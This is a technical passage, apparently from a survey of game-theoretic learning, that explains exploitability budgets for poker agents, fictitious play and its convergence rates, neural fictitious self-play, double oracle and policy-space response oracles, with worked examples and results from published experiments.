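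2. Compare the frequencies with those of a near-equilibrium policy. Accept a difference only if a confidence interval puts it above ten percentage points. The intervals allow for repeated checking during a match.
3. Model the opponent as the near-equilibrium policy shifted by the smallest difference that the interval allows.
4. Compute restricted responses to this model, trying higher values of p in turn.
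5. Compute an exact best response to each candidate and discard any candidate that exceeds the budget.

Because of the last step, an error in the model may cost the program winnings but cannot take it over the budget. Li and Huang tested the program against 24 opponents that they had designed, in matches of 800 hands. The winnings below are chips per hand above the game value, averaged over the last fifth of each match:

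| Method | Winnings | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Exact best response to the real opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Coin toss between equilibrium and a best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with the budget check | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Equilibrium until test hands prove that a best response pays | 0.034 | not computed |

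Li and Huang emphasise that their method won about six times as much as the cautious one in the last row. But fixing p at 0.5 did nearly as well and also happened to stay within the budget, so the main benefit of the check is that it guarantees staying within the budget. The coin toss won slightly more but was over 13 times as exploitable as the budget allowed. All the methods that had to learn about their opponents won less than a fifth of what an exact best response would have won.

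The program also faced opponents that tried to exploit its adaptation. Some computed a new best response whenever it changed policy, while others faked a weakness and then attacked. Over 36,000 hands in three games, the program's expected loss never exceeded the computed exploitability by more than a small numerical tolerance. The definition of exploitability guarantees this limit, so the test mainly confirms that the software worked. The comparison with an unbudgeted version is more informative. Against opponents that faked a weakness in Leduc poker, that version lost 1.25 chips per hand, while the budgeted one lost only 0.009.

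The guarantee is weaker than in safe exploitation, since a budget of 0.15 permits an expected loss of 120 chips over 800 hands. The program also often found no weakness it could exploit. Twelve of the opponents deviated slightly from equilibrium in many situations. In a separate set of runs, the program acted against only one of them within 800 hands, and against seven within 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc poker, a best response could win at least 1.3 chips per hand from each of three opponents, but the program won nothing because the situations where they blundered came up too rarely.

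The exact check takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc poker but would be far too slow to repeat during a match of full-sized poker. An ordinary learned responder could not replace it, because the responder's winnings are only a lower bound on exploitability.

### The fraction of the best-response gain

Winnings are hard to compare between opponents, since some have far more to lose than others. Murgoci and colleagues therefore divide an agent's winnings from an opponent m by the most that any policy could win:

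fraction = (U(π, m) − v*) / (max over π′ of U(π′, m) − v*)

A value of 1 means the agent won as much as a best responder would, and 0 means it won only the game value. When players alternate seats, v* is 0 and the fraction is one average divided by another.

Murgoci and colleagues built AlphaExploitem by extending AlphaHoldem, a 2022 poker program that learned by playing against its own best saved versions. They added a neural network that reads the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. They trained the agent against older versions of itself and a set of simple weak players, such as one that nearly always raises, then tested it against these weak players and new ones.

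They give the fractions only in charts, but their averages allow a rough calculation. The table shows winnings per hand, with the last column dividing AlphaExploitem's average by the best response's:

| Game and opponents | Equilibrium policy | AlphaExploitem, history hidden | AlphaExploitem | Best response | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, familiar | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.94 |
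| Kuhn poker, new | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Leduc poker, familiar | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 | 0.72 |
| Leduc poker, new | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 | 0.60 |

Hiding the earlier hands removed at least half of the winnings in every case, which is good evidence that the agent adapts to its opponents during play. The fractions also qualify Murgoci and colleagues' conclusion that the agent exploits new opponents as well as familiar ones. In Leduc poker it won slightly more from the new opponents, but they were weaker, and it won a smaller share of what was available.

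The fraction is unstable when the opponent is close to equilibrium, because the divisor is close to zero, and Murgoci and colleagues left out one opponent for this reason. It also doesn't measure how exploitable the agent itself is. AlphaExploitem nearly broke even against an equilibrium policy, but an agent with badly chosen frequencies could do the same. Nearly all the weak players in the tests kept to one policy throughout. An opponent that pretends to have a weakness, as in Li and Huang's experiment, might do much better against AlphaExploitem.

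### Choosing a test

A developer who needs a guaranteed result should measure exploitability. If the likely opponents are known and will not adapt, winnings against them are more relevant, and the fraction of the best-response gain shows how much room for improvement remains.

In the many cases in between, the developer has to decide how much possible loss to accept for a given gain. The value of p can express a belief about how likely the opponent is to behave as expected, but that probability can't be derived from the game itself. Reporting results for several values of p or several budgets is therefore more useful than reporting them for only one. For example, Li and Huang found that raising the budget from 0.15 to 0.30 increased winnings against six of their opponents from 0.160 to 0.234 chips per hand.

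The report should give the winnings and the exploitability separately. At p = 3/4, the mixture of paper and rock loses a third of a point per game to a best responder, but its combined score of 1/24 looks like a small, safe profit.

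## Fictitious play and fictitious self-play

A best response to a policy can be used to train an agent as well as to test it. The simplest procedure is to replace the policy with a best response to it, find a best response to that, and repeat. In rock-paper-scissors, this cycles through the three moves, as self-play does. In fictitious play, which George Brown described in a RAND Corporation report in 1949 and published in 1951, each player instead chooses a best response in every round to the average of all of the other player's past choices. The output is the average of each player's choices.

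### Six rounds by hand

If b_t is the best response chosen in round t, the average changes as follows:

average after round t = (1 − 1/t) · average after round t − 1 + (1/t) · b_t

In rock-paper-scissors, both players have the same options and payoffs. If both open with rock and break ties the same way, they always make the same move, so one record of past moves is enough for both. Against the moves in this record, rock would have earned the number of scissors minus the number of papers. Paper would have earned rocks minus scissors, and scissors would have earned papers minus rocks. Both players next choose the move with the highest total.

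| Round | Move | Record (rock, paper, scissors) | Totals (rock, paper, scissors) | Exploitability of the average | Exploitability of the newest policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | −1, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | −2, 1, 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | −1, 0, 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 0, −1, 1 | 1/5 | 1 |
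| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 1, −2, 1 | 1/6 | 1 |

The exploitability of the average is the highest total divided by the number of rounds. It falls steadily, although after six rounds the average is still far from uniform, with scissors at 1/2 and rock at 1/6. The newest policy does not improve, however long the run lasts, because it is always a single move and its best response beats it every time.

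In round four, paper and scissors were tied, and the run above chose scissors. The highest total stays at 1 only if every tie goes to the move that has just caught up. Most tie-breaking rules don't do this, so progress is slower. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, works out what happens if ties always go to rock over paper, and to paper over scissors. The players then switch to the next move after 1 round, then after 3 more, then 5, 7 and so on. After 900 rounds the highest total is 20, so the average has an exploitability of 1/45 instead of 1/900.

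The slowdown comes from the players repeating the old move at a tie, which puts the new move a point ahead and raises the highest total by 1. With Wang's rule, this happens at two out of every three changes of move. The three totals always add up to zero. When two moves are tied at H, the third is therefore at −2H and needs about 3H rounds to catch up, so each run of repeated moves lasts longer as H grows. After n runs, n² rounds have passed and the highest total is about 2n/3, so the exploitability is about 2/(3√t) after t rounds.

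### What the averages converge to

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that fictitious play solves every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (Moon, 2026) states the result precisely. For any ε > 0, the pair of averages eventually stays within ε of the set of equilibria, regardless of the tie-breaking rule or the players' initial beliefs about their opponents.

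The theorem does not guarantee that the averages settle on one equilibrium. Suppose player one picks heads or tails. Player two can name heads or tails, paying 1 if it matches player one's pick and nothing otherwise, or pay 1/4 to name neither. Player one can guarantee 1/4 by picking heads with any probability from 1/4 to 3/4. Moon proved that in a class of games that includes this one, player one's average never converges to a single policy if the player starts without a record. This does not affect exploitability, because every policy in that range is optimal. Exploitability is therefore a better measure of progress than whether the probabilities have stopped moving.

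The averages also converge in some games that are not zero-sum. Moon lists potential games, in which a single function of everyone's actions rises whenever one player gains by switching alone, and games in which one player has two actions, apart from cases with certain coincidental ties. But Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which the averages never converge.

Berger (2007) points out in *Brown's Original Fictitious Play* that Brown's players took turns, so the second player's record already included the first player's current move. Nearly all later authors let both players update at once. Robinson's proof covers both versions, but the order can matter in other games. Suppose two players get 1 each if they both choose left or both choose right, and nothing otherwise. If they start with different choices and update simultaneously, both switch and fail to match again.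 If ties are broken unluckily, this can continue forever, while each player's average approaches an even mix. That mix is an equilibrium worth 1/2 to each player, yet neither has earned anything. With Brown's order, the second player would match the first player's opening move immediately.

### How fast the averages converge

Papers on fictitious play usually measure progress by the duality gap, which is another name for NashConv in two-player zero-sum games. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, note that Robinson's proof implies an upper limit on the gap. If the players have m and n actions, then up to a constant the gap is at most

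t^(−1/(m + n − 2))

With ten actions each, the exponent is −1/18, so halving this limit takes 2¹⁸ (about 260,000) times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured that the gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t in every game, so halving it would take only four times as many rounds. The gap shrinks at exactly this rate in rock-paper-scissors with Wang's rule for ties.

Daskalakis and Pan disproved the strong form of Karlin's conjecture, which allows ties to be broken in any way. In their game, both players name a number from 1 to n, and the row player wins a point if the numbers match. They found a way of breaking ties that makes the gap shrink only as t^(−1/n).

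This left open whether the conjecture held with a fixed rule for ties. In *Fast Convergence of Fictitious Play for Diagonal Payoff Matrices* (2019), Abernethy, Lai and Wibisono proved that it holds for the number-matching game and similar games if the players always choose the tied action that comes first in a fixed order. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) proved the same rate for generalised versions of rock-paper-scissors when both players start the same way.

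Wang then disproved the weaker form with a game in which each player has ten actions. No ties occur after the first round, yet the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). Nine of the actions form three linked copies of rock-paper-scissors. The players spend a long stretch in one copy before moving to the next, and the links between copies cancel much of their progress, so they start each stretch almost afresh.

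In November 2026, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono extended this to ever slower rates in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*. For every integer k ≥ 2, they constructed a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k), again with a prescribed first move and no ties after it. With 20 actions, halving the gap takes 16 times as many rounds, and with 76 actions it takes 256 times as many. Each game adds actions to the previous one, and these actions repeatedly restore the conditions for another long stretch of slow play. They developed the construction with help from ChatGPT and Gemini and checked the proof in Lean, a language for computer-verified mathematics.

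So no single power of t bounds the gap in every zero-sum game. Researchers still don't know whether games without ties can be as slow as Robinson's limit allows, or which features of a game guarantee Karlin's rate. The slow examples were designed as worst cases. In Daskalakis and Pan's preliminary simulations, fictitious play converged at about the rate Karlin had conjectured in games with random payoffs, and also in their own game when ties were broken at random.

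Fictitious play is slow partly because it takes steps of a fixed size. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026), in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize*, recall that a continuous-time version, in which the averages move smoothly and cannot overshoot, closes the gap at the faster rate of 1/t. Their own variant chooses each step to make the gap as small as possible. Starting from rock, it moves two thirds of the way to paper and reaches an exploitability of 1/3 in one step. Paper and scissors are then tied as best responses, and if the program picks paper again, any further step increases exploitability. They therefore require a small minimum step, and they prove that the variant also converges at a rate of 1/t, with a constant that depends on the game.

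### Approximate responses and averages in game trees

In full-sized poker, a learner can usually neither find exact best responses in every round nor keep an exact average of all of them. Leslie and Collins (2006) proved that fictitious play can tolerate both kinds of error. In the form used by Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, each player's average Π changes by

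Π_(t+1) = (1 − α_(t+1)) · Π_t + α_(t+1) · (b_t + M_(t+1))

The response b_t earns within ε_t of the most possible against the other players' averages, α is the step size and M is the error in averaging. Convergence holds in the same kinds of games, including two-player zero-sum games, under these conditions:

- The step sizes shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite. If the sum were finite, the average could stop short of an equilibrium.
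- The shortfall ε_t shrinks to zero.
- The averaging errors cancel out or fade, so that their combined effect over any stretch of training eventually disappears. The length of a stretch is the sum of its step sizes.

Brown's version has α = 1/t and no errors.

Averaging is also harder in a game with several moves. A player could list every pure policy and average over the list, but such lists grow exponentially. Player two in Kuhn's three-card poker already has 64 pure policies for only six information states. Heinrich and colleagues therefore average at each information state and weight each policy by its reach x, the probability that the player's own earlier actions lead there. If the old average π has weight λ₁ and the new response β has weight λ₂, the probability of action a at information state u is

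[λ₁ · x_π(u) · π(a | u) + λ₂ · x_β(u) · β(a | u)] / [λ₁ · x_π(u) + λ₂ · x_β(u)]

Suppose player one holds the Queen in Kuhn poker. One policy passes a quarter of the time and then folds to a bet, while another always passes and then calls. If the player chooses between them with equal probability before each hand, they will be following the second policy in 4/5 of the hands that begin with a pass. The average policy must therefore call a bet after passing with probability 4/5. Giving the two calling probabilities equal weight would produce a different policy, one that calls with probability 1/2.

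Heinrich and colleagues tested how much the weighting matters by running 400,000 rounds of exact best responses in Leduc poker. They repeated the experiment five times. With the correct weights, the policy always came much closer to equilibrium than with the simpler average, which produced noisy results.

### Fictitious self-play

The exact method still has to visit every state of the game in each round. Fictitious self-play, which Heinrich and colleagues introduced in the same paper, learns from sampled games instead. Each player uses reinforcement learning to find a best response to the other players' frozen average policies. It then learns its own average policy by supervised learning, training a model to predict its past best-response moves. If the training examples come from complete games, they already contain each situation as often as each past policy reached it, so the learner does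 not need to calculate the weights.

Each round poses a new reinforcement learning problem, but it differs little from the last one. In a two-player zero-sum game whose payoffs span a range R, suppose a response falls short of the best possible by ε. After the opponent's average has moved by a step of size α, the same response falls short by at most

ε + α · (R − ε)

With a range of 2, a shortfall of 0.1 and a step of 0.001, the new shortfall is at most 0.1019. The learner can therefore improve its previous response a little instead of starting again. Heinrich and colleagues left open whether a fixed amount of learning per round is enough to guarantee convergence.

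They gave the exact and the sampled method 300 seconds each. The exact method did better in ordinary six-card Leduc poker, but learned more slowly than the sampled one in a version with 60 cards. They also tested a game equivalent to the last betting round of limit Texas hold'em, with about 10 million states but about 4,000 information states. In a version where an expert had specified which hands each player was likely to hold, the sampled method reached a NashConv of 0.11 after 30 seconds, while the exact method was still above 0.26 after 300. The exact method spends equal time on likely and unlikely hands, whereas sampling concentrates on situations that come up often.

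### Neural fictitious self-play

The 2015 experiments stored a separate entry for each information state. Heinrich and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games*, replaced these tables with neural networks, which can apply what they learn in one situation to similar ones. Each player in neural fictitious self-play has two networks and two memories, and training works as follows:

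1. Before each game, the agent chooses which network to follow. It uses the best-response network with probability η, usually 0.1, and the average-policy network otherwise.
2. The agent stores every move, with the resulting reward and next situation, in its first memory. When this memory is full, new entries replace the oldest.
3. If it is following the best-response network, it also stores the situation and its chosen move in the second memory.
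4. It trains the best-response network on the first memory with DQN, a standard method that estimates the value of each action. This network's policy chooses the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves.
5. It trains the average-policy network to imitate the moves in the second memory.

The average-policy network is the main product of training, because it stands in for the average in Brown's procedure.

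The two memories have to discard old entries differently. The first should reflect how the opponents play now, so it should keep the most recent experience. The second has to represent the agent's whole history, so it uses reservoir sampling, which gives every entry the same chance of still being in memory, regardless of age. When Heinrich and Silver kept only recent moves in the second memory, training in Leduc poker diverged.

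The mixing parameter η has each agent play its best response in a tenth of games, which supplies best-response moves for the second memory. If every agent always followed its average policy, each could still learn a best response from the recorded games, but none would produce these moves. Mixing also means that opponents train against a policy shifted slightly from the current average in the direction it is about to move. Raising η to 0.5 made progress level off.

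With η = 1, the agents always play their newest responses, and the method becomes ordinary DQN with a second network that only records the average policy. Heinrich and Silver tried several settings for this version and kept the best. The newest policy was highly exploitable, as expected for a policy that hardly randomises, but the recorded average did not approach an equilibrium either. They attribute this to the narrow and rapidly changing range of situations that such agents meet. In this experiment, averaging past policies was not enough, and the agents also had to play against one another's averages during training.

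### Poker results from 2016 and later tests

In Leduc poker, neural fictitious self-play reached an exploitability of 0.06, about what the exact method achieves after 1,000 rounds, and larger networks reached lower exploitability. The result was notable in 2016, when common deep reinforcement learning methods failed to approach an equilibrium even in this small game.

Heinrich and Silver then trained an agent for limit Texas hold'em without grouping hands or supplying any knowledge of poker beyond the rules, and tested it against the top three programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition. The agent lost to all three, by 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand to escabeche, 17 to SmooCT and 14 to Hyperborean, with margins of error of about 9. The match results support Heinrich and Silver's conclusion that their agent was competitive with superhuman programs, though Cepheus had already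 essentially solved the same game.

The matches also used a policy that always took the action the average-policy network rated most likely. During training, this policy lost about 20 per hand to SmooCT, while the average policy lost about 50. Removing the randomness may have helped against these fixed opponents while making the agent more exploitable. Heinrich and Silver did not report the exploitability of either policy, so the results do not show whether the agent was close to an equilibrium in the large game.

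Later tests found that the method could be slow even in tiny games. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) reported in *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* that it needed more than 10,000 iterations to converge in rock-paper-scissors and more than 3,000 in the simpler game of matching pennies, where ordinary fictitious play needed 200. It also failed to approach an equilibrium in Othello on a 4×4 board, but the agent converged when they replaced DQN with tree search guided by a neural network. Othello has no hidden information, so the agent does not need precisely balanced probabilities. The original method therefore probably failed there more because of poor best responses than because of the averaging.

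Neural fictitious self-play typically did worse than general-purpose reinforcement learning methods in the larger games for which Rudolph and colleagues computed exact exploitability. It also uses Brown's equal weighting, so a response from the first minutes of training counts as much as one from the last. Later methods weight more selectively, for example by having a learner play more often against the past opponents it beats least often.

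## Double oracle and policy-space response oracles

Fictitious play gives every past response the same weight, so it can favour a useful policy only by finding it again and again. Double oracle keeps one copy of each response and sets the weights by solving a small game. McMahan, Gordon and Blum, in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced the method in 2003. An oracle here is any procedure that returns a best response, and each player has one. The method works as follows:

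1. Form the restricted game, in which the players may use only the policies found so far, and compute a Nash equilibrium of it.
2. For each player, search the whole game for a best response to the other player's equilibrium policy.
3. If neither response earns more than the equilibrium policy it would replace, stop. Otherwise add the responses to the restricted game and repeat.

In rock-paper-scissors, with both players starting from rock, the run takes three rounds:

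| Policies found so far | Equilibrium of the restricted game | Best response | Exploitability of the equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Uniform mix | No move gains | 0 |

Exploitability stays at 1 in the second round because paper beats rock, so the restricted equilibrium is to always play paper. The population has still improved, because a player with both moves could play paper two thirds of the time and rock one third, which has an exploitability of only 1/3. Double oracle does not select this mixture because always playing paper is better in a restricted game without scissors.

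Exploitability can also rise from one round to the next. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost 0.2 points to rock and 0.1 to paper and scissors. Starting from that move, double oracle would produce policies with exploitabilities of 0.2, 1, 1 and 0. Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Policy Space Response Oracles*, that in the worst case exploitability keeps rising until the last round. A developer who stops early may therefore end up with a worse policy than they started with.

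### When the loop ends

In a finite game the loop must end, because every unfinished round adds at least one pure policy. When it ends, no response in the full game earns more than the restricted equilibrium, so neither player can gain by deviating and the restricted equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game. Before then, the payoffs of the two best responses bound the game value from above and below, and McMahan and colleagues stop once the bounds are close enough.

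Double oracle had to collect every policy in rock-paper-scissors, which would be impractical in a large game, but many games require far fewer. McMahan and colleagues tested it on a game in which a robot crosses a building while an adversary places sensors that the robot cannot detect. The robot's policies are paths, and a standard shortest-path algorithm finds its best responses. On a map of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements, double oracle finished in 18 seconds, after 30 rounds. Solving the whole game as one linear program took almost two and a half hours, partly because the computer ran short of memory. In one version with 32 possible placements, the adversary's optimal policy put 99% of its probability on four of them, and the robot never needed to consider paths that went far out of its way.

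Other games have a simple equilibrium that double oracle takes a long time to reach. Zhang and Sandholm (2024), in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games*, constructed a game in which each player names a whole number below some limit n. The player with the larger number wins one point, or two points if it is larger by exactly 1. The best response to 0 is 1, the best response to 1 is 2, and so on. If n is 1,000, the equilibrium is for both players to always name 999. But if both start from 0, double oracle adds the numbers one at a time, and exploitability stays at 2 for 999 rounds before dropping to 0.

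Even a small game can have this problem. If the players enter their numbers in binary, one digit per move and without seeing each other's digits, they can choose from about a million numbers in twenty moves. The number of rounds can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the game. For games written out as trees, as poker usually is, Zhang and Sandholm's proofs also assume that the method breaks ties in the least helpful way. They note that in practice tens or hundreds of rounds are usually enough to reach strong play, even in games far too large to list.

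### From double oracle to PSRO

Double oracle needs exact payoffs and exact best responses. In their 2017 paper, Lanctot and colleagues replaced both with estimates and allowed other ways of weighting the population. They called the result policy-space response oracles, or PSRO:

1. Start each player with one policy, such as random play.
2. Simulate matches between the policies and record the average results in a payoff table.
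3. Compute a meta-strategy for each player from the table.
4. For each player, train a new policy by reinforcement learning. Before each training game, draw the opponent's policy from its meta-strategy and keep it frozen.
5. Add the new policies to the populations, simulate the missing matches and return to step 3.

These methods output a final meta-strategy. A player who uses it draws one policy before the game and follows that policy to the end. DeepMind based its training leagues for StarCraft II on similar ideas.

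The procedure in step 3 is the meta-strategy solver, and several older methods differ only in which solver they use. Suppose the opponent has three saved policies and a fourth still in training:

| Weights on the three saved policies | Weight on the policy in training | Resulting method |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | Independent learning, in which both sides train against each other's current version |
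| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | Iterated best response |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | Fictitious play |
| An equilibrium of the restricted game | 0 | Double oracle |

In rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play still has an exploitability of 1/3 after three rounds, when double oracle has already finished.

A policy trained only against the restricted equilibrium can lose to policies that the equilibrium leaves out. In the second round of rock-paper-scissors, the learner meets only paper and learns scissors, which loses to the rock that the equilibrium has dropped. In a large game, a response trained this way may play badly against most of the population. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every policy a minimum probability of γ/(K + 1), where K is the number of saved policies and γ sets the amount of exploration. With nine saved policies and γ = 0.4, each is the opponent in at least 4% of training games.

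Their own solver, projected replicator dynamics, starts from some mixture and changes the probability x of each policy at the rate

x · (u − ū)

Here u is the policy's expected payoff in the restricted game and ū is the average payoff of the current mixture. A policy with an above-average payoff gains probability, and the solver raises any probability that falls below the minimum back to it. In Leduc poker, a γ of 0.4 gave the lowest NashConv, while 0.1 won the most from a fixed opponent.

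Researchers have since designed many other solvers by hand. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, had a language model repeatedly rewrite a solver's code and favoured the versions that reached low exploitability in four small games. They used exact payoffs and exact best responses so that results differed only because of the solvers. The search could also choose different solvers for training and for the final mixture, and the winning program used a different one for each.

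Li and colleagues then removed parts of this program to see which ones mattered. Several had no benefit outside the four games. The simplified solver, projection matching, repeatedly subtracts the population's average payoff from each policy's payoff, adds the difference to a running total for that policy, and sets new probabilities in proportion to the positive totals. It uses the average of these probabilities over all repetitions for both training and evaluation.

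After 100 rounds, the original and simplified solvers both ranked in the top three on all 18 games, and they had the lowest exploitability on 12. On the games held back from the search, the simplified solver's exploitability was typically about 13% lower than the original's. Li and colleagues ran the search only once and have no proof that either solver converges.

### A test in every round

Double oracle measures exploitability as it goes, because the gains of the two new responses over the current meta-strategies add up to NashConv.

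In PSRO the responses are learned, so the sum is only a lower bound. This is worse than in an ordinary test because the same learner produces the opponents for both training and testing. If it cannot find a weakness, the population never learns to cover it and the estimate does not reveal it. Bighashdel and colleagues' survey uses the term "resource-bounded" Nash equilibrium for a result that the available learner cannot improve on.

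### Swapping partners in laser tag

Lanctot and colleagues first used their method to study a problem with independent learning. In their version of laser tag, two agents move around a small grid, each seeing only nearby cells, mostly those in front of it. An agent that hits the other twice with a beam earns a point and sends the other back to a starting position. The agent that was hit loses no points, so the agents' total reward can be high or low.

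They trained pairs of agents several times, changing only the random seed, and then matched player one from one run with player two from another. If D is the average total reward of agents that trained together and O is the average for swapped pairs, the proportional loss is (D − O)/D. The table compares independent learners with a population method:

| Map | Independent: together | Independent: swapped | Loss | Population: together | Population: swapped | Loss |
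|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30.4 | 20.0 | 34% | 28.2 | 26.6 | 6% |
| Medium | 23.1 | 9.1 | 61% | 27.0 | 23.5 | 13% |
| Large | 20.2 | 5.7 | 72% | 18.7 | 15.9 | 15% |

(For the medium map the paper gives losses of 62.5% and 8.2%, which do not match its own averages.)

The independent learners had adapted to the habits of one particular partner. They lost up to 72% of their reward when paired with an agent they had not trained with, even though it was trained by the same algorithm on the same map. In two other games on similar grids, collecting apples and meeting at a destination, agents lost almost no reward, probably because they needed to coordinate less.

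The population method was deep cognitive hierarchies, a parallel version of PSRO. The developer chooses the number of levels in advance, here ten, and trains a policy at every level at the same time. Each policy trains against a mixture of the others at its own level and below, and the bottom level plays at random. Ten levels may be more than necessary for this game, since five reduced the loss on the large map almost as much.

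Swapping partners is a much milder test than a best responder, because nobody trained the new partners to beat the agent.

### Two rankings in Leduc poker

In the same paper's Leduc poker comparison, PSRO and its parallel version won more than neural fictitious self-play did against three fixed programs: a random player, a policy from 500 iterations of CFR, and a version of that policy that always took its most likely action. Both versions of PSRO reduced NashConv faster at first, but then levelled off and ended with higher exploitability than neural fictitious self-play.

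Lanctot and colleagues think the difference in exploitability comes from how each method randomizes. PSRO draws one complete policy at the start of the game, and its runs in Leduc poker stopped after at most 20 rounds of training. Deep in the game tree, only a few of PSRO's policies may still be consistent with the moves so far, which leaves little freedom to balance the probabilities. Neural fictitious self-play trains a network to give suitable probabilities in each situation separately.

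A later variant, extensive-form double oracle, builds the restricted game from actions instead of complete policies. Player two in Kuhn's three-card poker has six information states with two actions each. If the population contains two policies that choose opposite actions everywhere, PSRO can only mix those two, but extensive-form double oracle can combine their actions into all 64 pure policies. Zhang and Sandholm note that the number of rounds it needs is at most polynomial in the size of the game tree.

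### Parallel training and its failures

PSRO trains its policies one after another, often from scratch, and each may take a long time to train in a large game. In *Pipeline PSRO*, McAleer, Fox and colleagues (2020) tested two earlier ways of training the policies in parallel and found that neither reliably reached an equilibrium, even in small games.

In deep cognitive hierarchies, the lower levels never stop training, so a small change at one level alters the target for the level above, and the effect spreads upwards. In random matrix games with 60 policies per player, the method almost never converged, even with exact best responses, unless the learning rate shrank over time. The method also needs one parallel worker for each policy in the final population.

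The other method, rectified PSRO, trains each policy only against opponents it already beats or draws with, which is meant to develop its strengths. In a counterexample from McAleer and colleagues, rock-paper-scissors has a fourth move that wins 2/5 of a point from each of the other three. Always playing the fourth move is the equilibrium. Starting from rock, the method adds paper and then scissors, and the restricted equilibrium becomes the uniform mix. It then trains a response for rock against an equal mix of rock and scissors. Against that mix, rock earns 1/2 and the fourth move only 2/5, so the best response is rock again. The same happens for paper and scissors, and training ends without the fourth move. Training an ordinary best response to the uniform mix would have added the fourth move immediately.

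Pipeline PSRO also arranges its workers in levels, but the lowest worker trains only against finished policies. When that worker stops improving, the method freezes its policy permanently and starts a new worker at the top. Meanwhile, the higher workers train against opponents that are still changing, which gives them a head start. Because every policy finishes training against a fixed target, the method has the same guarantee as double oracle if the responses are exact.

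In Leduc poker, with three workers, Pipeline PSRO reached an exploitability of 0.4 almost twice as fast as a simpler parallel version. That is still a weak policy, since 100 rounds of CFR reach about 0.1. The larger test was Barrage Stratego, a board game in which each player has eight pieces whose identities the opponent cannot see. Pipeline PSRO won 71% of its games against four existing programs, though earlier programs for the game could not beat intermediate human players. McAleer and colleagues also reported that each new response won less from the population than the one before, but these winnings are only lower bounds on exploitability.

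Other variants try to use fewer simulated games or less training experience, including the joint-experience method of Bighashdel and colleagues and the method proposed in *Simulation-Free PSRO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

### Rewarding new kinds of policy

A learned response may turn out to be nearly a copy of a policy that the population already has. Many variants therefore add a bonus for being different:

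training objective = payoff against the meta-strategy + λ · diversity

Some diversity measures compare how policies behave, such as the actions they take or the situations they reach. Others compare the results policies get when they play against the existing population.

Adding a policy that differs from the others does not always make a population harder to beat. In rock-paper-scissors, a new move that lost to everything would be very unlike rock and paper, but adding it would not help the population. Bighashdel and colleagues describe a later method, policy-space diversity, that tries to avoid this problem. It gives a bonus to policies that lie outside the set of mixtures the population can already form, because a larger set may contain a less exploitable mixture.

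### More than two players, or shared interests

Outside two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium of the restricted game is a poor choice of meta-strategy because it can be very hard to compute and there may be several. If new policies are always trained against the same one, the population may never learn to handle the others.

For these games, Marris and colleagues proposed joint PSRO, which uses correlated equilibria. The trusted device recommends a complete policy from the population to each player, once, before the game starts. The new responses are policies that would earn a player more than following these recommendations. If the responses are exact, the method converges to a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium of the full game, depending on which kind the solver uses.

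A game usually has many correlated equilibria, so the solver also needs a rule for choosing among them. Marris and colleagues choose the one that spreads probability most evenly, as measured by

1 − Σ over a of σ(a)²

where σ(a) is the probability of combination a. Correlated equilibria form a convex set, so this rule always picks exactly one. The solver can also insist that every deviation lose as much as possible. In the example of two drivers at a junction, this stricter version selects the fair traffic light.

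### Choosing the policy that helps the population most

Standard PSRO finds a good response to the current meta-strategy without checking whether the response improves the population. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, use population exploitability to check this. It is the exploitability of the best mixture that a population Π can form:

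PE(Π) = min over mixtures σ of Π of exploitability(σ)

In the run that starts from rock, population exploitability falls from 1 to 1/3 to 0, while the exploitability of the restricted equilibrium stays at 1 for the first two steps and then falls to 0. Population exploitability cannot rise as the population grows, because every old mixture is still available. An earlier variant, Anytime PSRO, used the least exploitable mixture as its meta-strategy but added each response without comparing it with alternatives.

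Zhang and colleagues proved that for any solver that uses only the payoffs within the restricted game, and any number N, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with N policies in which PSRO with that solver either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every policy. The solver cannot account for policies outside the population, so a game can be designed to make the response to its output of little use. Some of these games have an equilibrium that uses only S policies, and a solver with access to the full game could find it after adding at most S + 2 policies.

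Their method, Global PSRO, therefore trains several responses and chooses among them:

1. Form a pool of meta-strategies. One comes from a standard solver, and the others are random mixtures of the population.
2. Train a single neural network that takes a meta-strategy as input and plays a response to it. This gives one candidate policy for each meta-strategy.
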